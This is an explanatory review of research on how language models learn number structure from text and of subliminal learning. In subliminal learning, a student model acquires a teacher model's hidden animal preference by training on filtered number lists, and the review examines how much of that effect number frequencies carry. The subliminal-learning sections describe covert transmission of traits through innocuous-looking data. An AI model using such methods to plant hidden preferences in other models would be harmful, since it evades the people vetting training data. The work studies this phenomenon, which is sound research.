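Even when the text contains the right information, a model may not arrange its embeddings accordingly. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on the original text, some with two different optimizers. The optimizers were AdamW, which is standard, and Muon, a newer one for the weight matrices inside a network. The architectures included Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which are recurrent networks that read text in order and summarize it in a fixed-size memory.

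| Architecture | $\kappa$ for the last digit with Muon | With AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

For the transformer, changing the optimizer did about as much harm as cutting the context from 1,024 tokens to 64. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, and Muon updated only the matrices in the layers. Muon must therefore have affected the embeddings indirectly, by changing how the rest of the network learned. Muon wasn't always better, as the results for Mamba-2 show.

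Word2vec vectors trained on the same text had a kappa of 29.3%, and vectors calculated from a table of positive PMI values had 27.1%. This similarity is unsurprising, since Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec approximately factorizes such a table. The transformer scored 45.0% even with only one number visible per segment, so it must extract more from the words around a number than these methods do from pair counts.

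The LSTM is the most striking case. Its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the probe did no better than guessing. Reducing the network from 12 layers to 4 didn't help. To find out why, Fu and colleagues looked at the within-class scatter matrix $S_W$, which describes how numbers with the same last digit vary around their average in each direction. The best single direction for separating the groups is the one with the highest ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. That ratio, $\lambda$, lies between two limits:

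$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(S_W)$ and $\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$ are the largest and smallest within-group variances in any direction. The ratio is near its upper limit when the groups differ in directions of low within-group variance, and near its lower limit when they differ in directions of high within-group variance. In the LSTM, the largest variance was 8,569 times the smallest. For $T = 10$, this makes the upper limit about 77,000 times the lower one, so we can tell very little from the spectrum about whether a probe will work. The LSTM's actual ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

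Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are standard in transformers. Adding them to the 12-layer LSTM reduced the spread of variances from 8,569 to 1,048 and raised kappa to 85% for even and odd and 39% for the last digit. This comparison is better evidence than the one between the LSTM and the transformer, because those two models also differed in size and in dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

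The original LSTM trained on the same text as the other models, so it saw the same co-occurrences. If Fu and colleagues had run their data ablations only on that LSTM, every condition would probably have scored near zero, and they might have concluded that ordinary text contains nothing a model can use to learn last digits.

### Learning last digits from addition alone

A model can also acquire this structure without reading prose. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same design from scratch on addition problems, for 3 billion tokens. In one version the numbers had up to nine digits, so the tokenizer split the longer ones into two or three tokens. The probe scores for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers.

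A sum with longer numbers forces the model to work with remainders. Consider

$$512{,}734 + 301{,}589 = 814{,}323$$

The last tokens of the two numbers are 734 and 589. They add up to 1,323, but the last token of the answer is 323, the remainder after division by 1,000. The 1 carries over to the next group, where $512 + 301 + 1 = 814$. Every token of the answer follows the same rule:

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

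where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. Because the embeddings also score the possible answers, this rule acts on them directly. Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers are useful because these periods divide 1,000, so subtracting 1,000 leaves the remainder unchanged.

In the other version, every number and sum was below 1,000 and was a single token. These sums never wrap around, so the model could treat the numbers as points on a line. The last-digit probes stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random start. One of the two AdamW runs suddenly began to solve new problems after at least 1.5 billion tokens of training, but the other never did. A model can therefore add single-token numbers without the structure.

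There were only about 500,000 such problems, and the models saw each one about a thousand times, so the failure might be due to repetition rather than to the tokens. Another experiment makes this less likely. For sums of up to six digits, a tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits led to spikes and good probe scores, while one that gave most numbers a single token led to neither.

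The missing spikes in single-token addition also support the frequency explanation. The problems include every pair of numbers with a sum below 1,000, so round numbers are not unusually common. Without human writers' habit of using round numbers often, the spikes no longer appear automatically.

Fu and colleagues also tried other number bases. Models trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, as expected from the factors of 15. By the same reasoning, models trained in base 16 should learn remainders for 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the probes found none of them. The researchers point to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which arithmetic modulo 10 splits into independent arithmetic modulo 2 and modulo 5. Arithmetic modulo 15 splits in the same way, but arithmetic modulo 16 doesn't because 16 is a power of a single prime. This fits all three bases, but it means that divisibility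 alone doesn't explain the base 10 result either. Testing more bases would help, since models should learn remainders for the factors of the base in bases 12 and 14 but not in bases 8 and 9.

### What else the number perturbations remove

The packing limit removes text from view as well as other numbers. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found that digits make up 4.7% of the tokens in English web text if each digit has its own token. With up to three digits per token, the share would be between about 1.6 and 4.7%. Segments would then average about 21 to 62 tokens with one number and 170 to 490 with eight, compared with 1,024 in the original condition. These figures are rough because Fu and colleagues used a selection of educational pages, but they show that the gain from 45.0 to 77.2% could be partly due to the additional words.

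Kappa was 51.7% with context windows of 8 tokens and 72.0% with windows of 64. If the one-number segments were all between 21 and 62 tokens long, the loss of text alone should have left kappa between those two values. Kappa for these segments was 45.0%, which suggests that the missing numbers matter too.

However, numbers cluster in dates, tables and lists, so many of them are in much shorter segments than the average. The fragments of long numbers are an extreme case. The year 1999 consists of the tokens 199 and 9 with no text between them, so the boundary falls inside the year and the 9 has nothing before it in its segment. The limit of one number per segment therefore breaks up single numbers as well as the connections between different ones. A fairer comparison would cut the text into segments of the same lengths at places unrelated to the numbers.

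Swapping has a similar problem. It preserves the order of the number tokens but not which tokens belong together. If the tokens 199 and 9, from the year 1999, go into the phrase "12 apples and 5 pears", the result is "199 apples and 9 pears", which splits the year into two quantities. If the tokens 12 and 5 replace a year, they merge into 125. A slice of the stream can also run from one document into the next, which weakens the connection between its numbers, as the invented corpus showed. The kappa of 28.8% therefore probably underestimates how much a model could learn from intact sequences of numbers in unrelated text.

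The amount of training matters as well. In the original model, both $\Phi_T$ and the probe scores rose gradually during training. The released version of GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, has a kappa of 99.9% for the last digit, so 85.4% isn't the most a small model can reach. A perturbed model with a lower score may be learning the same structure more slowly, and one measurement at the end of training can't distinguish this from a permanent limit. Slower learning wouldn't explain the resampling result, because more training on the same distribution would provide no new clues.

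The low scores for 3, 7 and 9 are not permanent limits either. Kappa for division by 3 is 99.8% in Llama 3 8B, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reaches 84.4% for division by 7 and 92.0% for division by 9. The small models show what a network of that size can learn from 10 billion tokens of web text. Larger models train on trillions of tokens, including far more mathematics and code, and what they learn may depend on other properties of the text.

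### Does the structure help with arithmetic?

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the pretrained transformers on addition to see whether the probe scores have practical consequences. The model pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on resampled numbers, both for numbers of up to six digits and for numbers of up to nine.

The result fits the idea that well-arranged embeddings help with addition, but the two models differ in more than their last-digit structure. The resampled text contained no reliable information about numbers except their frequency. A model trained on it couldn't learn that 200 comes after 199, which numbers are large, or how the pieces of a long number fit together, and knowing any of this might speed up learning to add. Comparing the original model with models that have intermediate probe scores, such as those trained with shorter windows,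 would show whether the speed of learning follows the probe score, though those models also lack other information.

A more specific test would edit the embeddings and leave the pretraining alone. The method in *LEACE* changes a set of vectors as little as possible while giving every class the same average. Applied to last digits, it would reduce $\Phi_{10}$ to zero and leave most other information about the numbers in place. Researchers could then fine-tune the edited model on addition, along with a control model whose embeddings had an arbitrary division of the numbers into ten groups erased instead. If the last digits matter, the first model should learn more slowly than the control.

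Some evidence of this kind already exists for larger pretrained models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that some of the models' arithmetic errors come from embeddings that deviate from the wave-like pattern. Moving these embeddings closer to the pattern improved arithmetic accuracy, so the arrangement of the embeddings does affect these models' answers.

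## Preferences passed on through number sequences: resampling the carrier

When Fu and colleagues resampled the numbers in pretraining text, their models could learn only how often each number appears. A similar edit to fine-tuning data can do much less damage. An example comes from subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a preference by training on text that doesn't mention it. Researchers give a teacher model a preference, say for owls, and have it write lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

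Some property of the lists must carry the preference. It could be how often each number occurs, the order of the numbers, or how they depend on the prompt. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether the frequencies alone are enough.

### Training a student on a teacher's numbers

Most of the experiments use Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters that was trained to predict the next token but not to act as a chat assistant. To make a teacher that prefers dogs, the researchers fine-tuned it on 50 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the", each followed by "dog". The teacher then continued 100,000 prompts, each with a short introduction such as "Here is a number sequence:" and 10 to 20 random three-digit numbers. The researchers kept the continuations that were lists of one to ten whole numbers between 0 and 999, and trained each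 student on 10,000 of them. Control students were trained on lists from the original model, which had no special preference.

The score is the probability a student gives "dog" as the next word, averaged over 50 new phrases of the same kind. Students trained on the teacher's lists averaged 0.730, compared with 0.011 for the control students. The effect is specific to the teacher's animal. In 16 combinations of four animals and four models, that animal gained between 0.05 and 0.61, while no other animal gained more than 0.017.

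### Lists that keep only the frequencies

To isolate the frequencies, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's 10,000 lists. They then took the original model's lists and replaced every number with an independent draw from the teacher's first-number frequencies, keeping the prompts, the formatting and the length of each list. If the teacher began 3% of its lists with 347, about 3% of all the numbers in the resampled lists would be 347, regardless of the prompt or the other numbers in the list.

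They measure the result by retention, the share of the transfer that survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{p_{\text{resampled}} - p_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{control}}}$$

Each $p$ is the average probability of the target animal after training on that kind of list. For dogs in Pythia-160M, resampled lists gave 0.459, so

$$\frac{0.459 - 0.011}{0.730 - 0.011} = \frac{0.448}{0.719} \approx 62\%$$

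The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 42% to 82%, because the average covers only five ways of training the teacher. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other animals and two variants of the model. One variant read the same pretraining data in a different order, and the other also started from different random values.

| Retention | Pythia-160M | Different data order | Different order and starting values |
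|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 62% | 92% | 46% |
| Cat | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Lion | 52% | 40% | 72% |
| Pig | 69% | 91% | 47% |

All 12 values lie between 40 and 92%, and no model has the highest retention for every animal. Number frequencies alone can therefore transmit a substantial preference in these models.

This doesn't contradict the pretraining result, because Pythia-160M, unlike Fu and colleagues' models, was trained on ordinary text before the altered numbers. Its parameters may connect certain numbers with certain animals by accident. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Zur and colleagues that found such connections. Raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raised the probability of "087", and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls. These pairs can't be the whole explanation, though. According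 to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Schrodi and colleagues later found that preferences still transferred when training used only numbers without such a connection.

### Giving the same frequencies to different numbers

The resampled lists might work just because a few numbers dominate them. A model trained on very repetitive data could change in ways that have little to do with which numbers it repeats. Entropy measures how evenly the frequencies $p_n$ are spread:

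$$H = -\sum_n p_n \log_2 p_n$$

Entropy is low when a few numbers make up most of the data. Across 11 Pythia-160M models, the dog preference tended to transfer more strongly when the teacher's first numbers had lower entropy (rank correlation −0.77).

To test whether low entropy is enough, Tang and colleagues randomly shuffled the probabilities among numbers with the same number of digits. If 347 had a probability of 3% and 812 had 0.1%, 812 might end up with 3%. The shuffle doesn't change the entropy, which doesn't depend on which number has which probability. It also preserves the shares of one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

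This control covered dogs and cats in all three models. Transfer fell in all six comparisons, in five of them to near the control level. Particular numbers therefore have to appear often in the student's training data for transfer to occur, and a skewed distribution over other numbers usually isn't enough.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, report preliminary evidence for the same conclusion from an experiment without a teacher. They trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much each number pushed the model towards a chosen animal. When they repeated the training but left selected numbers out of the loss, the model's stated favourite animal changed. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds, as would be expected if the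 connections between numbers and animals were accidents of pretraining.

### One number against ten

The real and resampled lists for dogs also differ in length. The teachers in these experiments had learned to stop after naming an animal, because each training phrase ended with an end-of-text marker, and this behavior carried over to numbers. At the late stages of pretraining that the researchers examined, the teachers' lists averaged 1.0 to 1.2 numbers. The resampled lists took their lengths from the original model, which rarely stopped early, so they contained about ten numbers and gave a student roughly ten times as many to learn from.

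Retention can therefore exceed 100%. The researchers repeated the dog experiment with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining, with each checkpoint serving as both teacher and student. They also made a version in which each list consisted of a single resampled number.

| Pretraining steps | About ten resampled numbers | One resampled number |
|---|---|---|
| 115,000 | 111% | 61% |
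| 125,000 | 101% | 63% |
| 143,000 (final) | 62% | 29% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison. At the first two checkpoints, the frequencies alone reproduce about 60% of the transfer. In the finished model, they reproduce 29%, compared with 62% for the longer lists. The other values between 40 and 92% may also overestimate what the frequencies contribute, depending on how long the real lists were.

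Extra numbers help only if they come from the teacher's distribution. Transfer was stronger with three resampled numbers than with one in all six comparisons, but going from three to about ten didn't consistently strengthen it further. When the researchers resampled only the first number and kept the rest of the original model's list, transfer was weaker than with a single resampled number, apparently because the original model's numbers diluted the signal.

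The shortness of the real lists also limits what we can learn about order from the experiment, because a list with one number has no internal order to lose. The single-number version mainly removes the number's dependence on the prompt, so the missing 71% in the finished model is probably largely due to losing this dependence.

Some other ways of training the teacher led to longer lists. Twelve of these teachers, averaging between 1.5 and 5 numbers per list, had a mean retention of 47% at 115,000 steps, 54% at 125,000 and only 11% in the finished model. For teachers that wrote longer lists, the frequencies themselves must have carried less of the preference, because the absolute transfer from resampled lists was weaker even though all the resampled lists had about ten numbers. Longer lists have more order to lose, but that would not explain this weaker transfer.

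Using only first-number frequencies doesn't explain the low values either. For these 12 teachers, drawing from the frequencies at all positions gave 32% retention at 115,000 steps and 22% at 125,000, compared with 41% and 46% for first-number frequencies.

To see whether the teacher or the student caused the differences between checkpoints, the researchers combined eight teacher checkpoints with eight student checkpoints. Average retention ranged from 28% to 129% across teachers, but only from 76% to 92% across students trained for at least 95,000 steps. Retention after resampling therefore depends mostly on how the teacher encodes the preference in its numbers.

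### When the ratio becomes unstable

Retention divides by the transfer from real lists, so small errors matter greatly when that transfer is weak. In the experiments with different teachers and students, two reasonable choices of control data gave probabilities that differed by up to 0.023. An error of that size in the numerator has the following effect:

| Transfer from real lists | Change in retention |
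|---|---|
| 0.719 | 3 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 23 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 115 percentage points |

An error in the denominator is also magnified when the denominator is small, so Tang and colleagues don't interpret retention in that comparison where real lists raise the probability by less than 0.10. Retention was lower at early checkpoints. Single-number lists gave 4% at 75,000 steps and 14 to 24% from 85,000 to 105,000. Preferences transferred only weakly at some of these checkpoints, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the later ones.

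Even a stable ratio depends on the scale used to measure the dog preference. With log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same three average probabilities give a retention of 79% instead of 62%. Both figures measure how far the student's behaviour moves under one training recipe, not the percentage of the teacher's information that the frequencies contain.

### Weaker retention in other models

Resampling removed much more of the effect in OLMo. In four models with about a billion parameters, the number frequencies preserved between 5 and 36% of the transferred preference for elephants. Strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number per list, so list length doesn't obviously explain the difference. Longer training didn't help in the two cases the researchers checked, where transfer from resampled lists peaked after three to five passes through the data and then declined towards the control.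 But the OLMo experiments used a different animal and different training settings, so the contrast with Pythia can't be attributed to the model family alone.

Earlier experiments with larger chat models had found that number frequencies carried even less of the signal. According to Tang and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues shuffled all of a teacher's numbers across its responses in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and Schrodi and colleagues did the same in Qwen and Gemma models. Transfer fell sharply, and both groups concluded that the signal lay in the structure of the sequences rather than in particular numbers. Shuffling removes the same dependencies as resampling but keeps more information, because it preserves the full set of numbers. The larger drop in transfer in those models therefore can't be explained by a harsher edit.

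The training recipe may have contributed. Researchers usually train these students through an adapter, a small set of added weights whose size depends on its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a Qwen model picked up a preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and for eagles at rank 64. A recipe that works well for the real lists may not suit the shuffled ones, so a failure at one setting doesn't prove that a student can learn nothing from the frequencies.

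The teacher's numbers may also differ less from ordinary ones in these models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) compared lists from a Qwen teacher that loved pandas with lists from a neutral one. Both sets of lists had nearly the same unusually common numbers, such as 123 and 678. Given one list of each kind, a simple classifier would pick out the panda teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A difference too small to identify a single list could still add up over 10,000 lists, so this result doesn't rule out a signal in how often each number appears.

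The teachers also acquired their preferences differently. The panda teacher was an unmodified model instructed to love pandas, whereas fine-tuning had changed the Pythia teachers so much that they often stopped after one number. Tokenizers may matter too, since Qwen2.5 splits a two-digit number into two tokens, and Long and Paulo found that their method works best when a number has its own token. But Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, so tokenization can't explain the gap between those two.

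### Divergence tokens and frequencies

Schrodi and colleagues trace the effect to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. According to Amjith and colleagues, these tokens are rare, and leaving them out of the student's training removes most of the transfer. This is compatible with a signal in the overall frequencies, because a divergence token can contribute to either kind of signal.

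Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the original model answers each with 347 half the time and 812 the other half. A teacher that answers 347 to both prompts 80% of the time changes the overall frequencies, and resampling preserves that change. Another teacher might answer 347 to the first prompt 80% of the time and 812 to the second 80% of the time. Its overall frequencies are still half and half, so resampling removes its entire signal, even though its answers to each prompt differ from the original model's as much as the first teacher's do.

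We can put the two cases on one scale. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the signal in a response by how much the preference raises the logarithm of its probability. They prove that the average over the teacher's own responses is a Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Write $q(\cdot\mid x)$ for the teacher's distribution over a single number after prompt $x$, $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for the original model's, and $\bar q$ and $\bar p$ for their averages over all prompts. A general property of the divergence is that

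$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D\bigl(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr] \;\ge\; D(\bar q\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The left side is the signal in the numbers together with their prompts, and the right side is the signal in the frequencies alone. Both sides are 0.278 bits for the teacher that always favours 347. For the teacher whose choice depends on the prompt, the left side is the same but the right side is zero. Real teachers can fall anywhere between these extremes, so retention could be high in some Pythia models and low in Qwen even if divergence tokens carry the preference in both. Masking the divergence tokens in Pythia's real lists and measuring how the remaining frequencies change would test this directly.

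In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students on the teacher's probabilities for only the next number after each prompt, so the output had no order to learn from. The students still shifted more towards traits related to the teacher's than towards unrelated ones. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the probability of "green". This kind of transfer therefore doesn't require order among the output numbers. However, the experiment doesn't show that overall number frequencies would have been enough, because the students still saw the prompts and learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain more information than sampled numbers.

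### A preference is not a representation

Retention measures what a student predicts, whereas Fu and colleagues' probes measured how numbers were arranged in the embeddings. We can't infer from a probability of 0.459 for "dog" which hidden states changed, or whether resampled lists changed the same ones as real lists.

Other studies of subliminal learning do measure representations. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change in the teacher's hidden states when it is instructed to love an animal, and compared it with the change that fine-tuning causes in the student. The two directions became more similar during training, while for students of a neutral teacher the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Undoing the student's change along the student's own direction removed more than half of the preference, so this part of the representation influences the behaviour.

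Representations can also change without the expected behaviour. Amjith and colleagues trained 56 students on number sequences and then showed them unrelated images. In 53 of the students, the representations of these images had moved towards those of images of the teacher's trait. The movement was similar whether the teacher loved owls or hated them. But students of the owl-loving teacher named the owl as their favourite in 9% of sampled answers, while students of the owl-hating teacher never did.

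A student trained on permuted frequencies might also have changed internally, even if its probability for "dog" is near the control level. Comparing the hidden-state changes of students trained on real, resampled and permuted lists would show whether the frequencies produce the same internal change as the teacher's own lists, or a different one that leads to a similar answer.

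## Redundant and interacting signals across the cases

Removing a signal from the training text had very different effects in the cases so far. Models still represented the months in a circle without the months' direct co-occurrences, the number probe lost part of its accuracy, and number frequencies alone transmitted most of a preference in some models and little in others. The damage from removing a signal depends on which other signals remain in the text, so it is not a reliable measure of the signal's importance. A single ablation can make an important signal look irrelevant, or make one of two signals look like the whole explanation.

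### Two signals, four texts

If two signals, A and B, might produce a feature, a full comparison requires four texts: one with both signals, one with only A, one with only B and one with neither. We write $v(AB)$, $v(A)$, $v(B)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ for the measurements on models trained on these texts with the same recipe.

Signal A is necessary if the feature disappears without it, so that $v(B) = v(\varnothing)$. It is sufficient if it produces the full feature by itself, so that $v(A) = v(AB)$. The signals are redundant if each is sufficient. They interact if the effect of one depends on the presence of the other:

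$$\Delta = [v(AB) - v(B)] - [v(A) - v(\varnothing)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of A when B is present, and the second is its effect when B is absent. Three invented cases show how much a single removal can hide:

| | Either signal is enough | The feature needs both | The effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Only B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
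| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of removing A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of removing B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Interaction $\Delta$ | −100 | 100 | 0 |

If either of two signals is enough to produce a feature, removing just one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. If the feature needs both, a researcher who removes only one will mistake it for the whole cause.

Philosophers call the first situation overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it. Mueller is writing about switching off parts of a trained network, but the same logic applies to training data. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*,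 likewise warn that redundancy can make a true cause of a disease appear not to be one.

Kenneth Rothman introduced an epidemiological model for this problem in 1976. As the *Educational note* on types of causes explains, a disease can have several sufficient causes, each a combination of factors that together produce it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) gives the example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water is not enough to cause it, but if every sufficient combination includes contaminated water, the water is necessary. In *Unraveling Causality*, Suzuki (2025) distinguishes the question "what if?", which can be answered by comparing outcomes with and without one factor, from "why does it happen?", which requires knowing the sufficient combinations. Removing one property from a text is a comparison of the first kind, so it answers only "what if?"

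Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. For training data, this means starting with text that has neither signal and restoring one. If either signal is enough to produce the feature, restoring just one brings the feature back, which reveals an effect that removing one signal at a time would miss.

Testing signals by removing one, or by restoring one alone, can still fail when there are three. If any two are enough, removing one has no effect because two remain, and restoring one has no effect because one is too few, so all three look irrelevant in both tests. Finding the pattern requires texts with different pairs of signals, and a complete comparison of $n$ signals takes $2^n$ texts.

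### A two-by-two table for last digits

The number experiments by Fu and colleagues come close to a complete comparison of two signals. One is the pairing of numbers with the surrounding words, and the other is the relationship between numbers in the same passage. The scores are Cohen's kappa for a probe that reads off the last digit:

| | Numbers can inform one another | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
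| **Numbers match their text** | 85.4 (original) | 45.0 (one number per segment) |
| **They do not** | 28.8 (swapped) | about 0 (resampled) |

Breaking the pairing with the text lowers the score by 56.6 points, from 85.4 to 28.8. Hiding the other numbers lowers it by 40.4 points, from 85.4 to 45.0. These drops add up to 97.0 points, more than the original 85.4. The effects of the signals alone, 45.0 and 28.8, add up to only 73.8.

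The total is off by 11.6 points in both directions, which is the interaction $\Delta$. Each signal adds 11.6 points more when the other is present, so by this measure they are complementary rather than redundant.

As shares of 85.4, the drops after removal are 66% and 47%, or 114% in total. Epidemiologists often get such totals from the attributable fraction, the share of a disease that would not occur without some risk factor. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that fractions calculated for one factor at a time usually add up to more than 100%. The same heart attack can count towards both high blood pressure and high cholesterol if preventing either would have prevented it. She cites a 1978 paper on nature and nurture in which the statistician Oscar Kempthorne rejects any attempt to divide causality among factors that jointly determine an outcome.

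### What a Shapley average settles

Game theory offers a way to make the shares add up. The Shapley value, originally a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members, adds the members one at a time, credits each with the gain at that moment, and averages over all possible orders. With two signals there are two orders. The pairing with the text adds 45.0 points if it comes first and 56.6 if it comes second, so

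$$\phi_{\text{text}} = \frac{45.0 + 56.6}{2} = 50.8, \qquad \phi_{\text{numbers}} = \frac{28.8 + 40.4}{2} = 34.6$$

These add up to exactly 85.4 because the gains in each order add up to that total. Fu and colleagues mention Shapley values, which other researchers use to credit individual training examples, as an analogy for their approach, but do not calculate them for their own signals.

The calculation gives each signal half of the interaction, which adds 5.8 points to the effect it has alone. This equal split is a reasonable convention rather than a finding about the model. In the table of invented cases, the Shapley values are 50 and 50 in all three columns, so the average doesn't distinguish two redundant signals from two signals that are each useless alone.

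The pairing of numbers with text contributes 45.0, 50.8 or 56.6 points, depending on the measure. It adds 45.0 points on its own, the model loses 56.6 points without it, and 50.8 is the average of the two. None of these is the single correct figure, and the four original scores are more informative than any of them.

### How the choice of scale changes the interaction

Even these figures assume that points of kappa are comparable. Kappa corrects for guessing, but a rise from 0 to 10% need not represent as much learning as a rise from 75 to 85%. To see how much this matters, we can convert the probe's accuracy $a$ to two other common scales. One is the log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The other is the information that the probe's answer gives about the last digit. If its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong digits, this is

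$$\log_2 10 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{9}$$

The next table gives the gains over the resampled text on each scale, taking its kappa as exactly zero.

| Scale | Text pairing alone | Other numbers alone | Both | Interaction as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa (points) | 45.0 | 28.8 | 85.4 | 14% |
| Log-odds | 2.22 | 1.62 | 4.09 | 6% |
| Information (bits) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 2.34 | 53% |

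The two signals are nearly additive when measured in log-odds, but when measured in bits, more than half of what the model learns about last digits seems to require both. These results come from the same experiment, so saying that the signals "interact strongly" has no definite meaning unless the scale is specified. The ranking of the signals is more stable, as the text pairing contributes more on all three scales, with a Shapley share of 57 to 60%.

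Changing the feature can change the sign of the interaction as well as its size. For telling even numbers from odd ones, kappa is 96.1% with the original text and 85.9% with one number per segment. Hiding the other numbers thus lowers kappa by 10.2 points, compared with 40.4 for the last digit. If the model trained on swapped numbers has a kappa above 10.2% for even and odd, the interaction is negative, and the two signals are partly redundant for this feature even though they are complementary for the last digit. Its kappa is probably above that threshold, because these models generally do much better on even and odd than on the last digit.

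The share also depends on how broadly we define a signal. Levine points out that being over 15 could have an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer, which would reveal nothing about its causes. Similarly, if we count everything that resampling removes as one signal, "co-occurrence", it accounts for all 85.4 points. This rules out frequency as an explanation but doesn't identify which co-occurrences the model depends on.

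### Are the four corners what they seem?

The two-by-two table is also only approximate, because the perturbations have side effects. The limit of one number per segment hides much of the surrounding text, and swapping breaks up some numbers and sequences. These side effects could produce the entire interaction of 11.6 points. If intact sequences of numbers in unrelated text gave a kappa of 40.4% instead of 28.8%, the interaction would be zero.

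The effect of hiding the other numbers is similarly uncertain. The drop in kappa is 27.0 points, rather than 40.4, when the one-number model is compared with the model with 64-token windows, which had a kappa of 72.0%. That comparison probably errs in the other direction and understates the effect, since short windows also hide some numbers from one another.

The score is most certain when neither signal is present, because it should be near zero no matter how the researcher produces a text that preserves only frequencies.

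An example from subliminal learning shows how misleading an impure corner can be. Tang and colleagues asked whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share the same random starting weights or the same order of pretraining data. The table gives the share of students who preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

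| | Same data order | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| **Same starting values** | 97%, gain of 35.3 | 47%, gain of 6.0 |
| **Different starting values** | 16%, gain of 1.9 | 19%, gain of 0.8 |

Neither shared property is necessary for transfer, since some preference transferred even between models that shared neither, with a gain of 61.1 points in one case. But sharing both seems to help far more than the separate effects would suggest, so the two properties appear to interact.

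The teacher and student in the top left corner are copies of the same finished model, and most of the large gain there probably comes from their identical trained weights rather than from an interaction between starting values and data order. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with the original starting values and data order, but on 8 graphics processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences that result can grow during training. Transfer between the original and the retrained model was only about as strong as between models that shared their starting values but not their data order.

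### Redundancy in the circle of months

The months come closest to fitting the column in which either signal is enough. Their circle appears when both signals are present. Storan and colleagues found that it also appears with only the associations among the months, and Karkada and colleagues found that it appears with only seasonal words. Without either signal, the months lose their calendar order. These results cover all four combinations of the two signals, but they come from different texts and from calculated word vectors rather than from a single experiment.

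The circle's survival therefore shows that the direct links between months are unnecessary, but not that ordinary training ignores them. With the complete table, the method fits the associations between months along with all the others, and they support the same seasonal pattern. A yes-or-no test of whether the months are in the right order can't detect a contribution that only makes the circle larger or more precise.

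Mueller similarly argues that when several causes in a neural network produce the same effect, each usually adds to its strength and so makes a measurable difference. A continuous measure may therefore detect a contribution from a cause that looks purely redundant on a yes-or-no measure. Karkada and colleagues use a continuous measure, the error in reconstructing the months' arrangement from other words. This error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of helper words, so using four times as many words halves it. No single seasonal word is necessary, but each makes a small difference.

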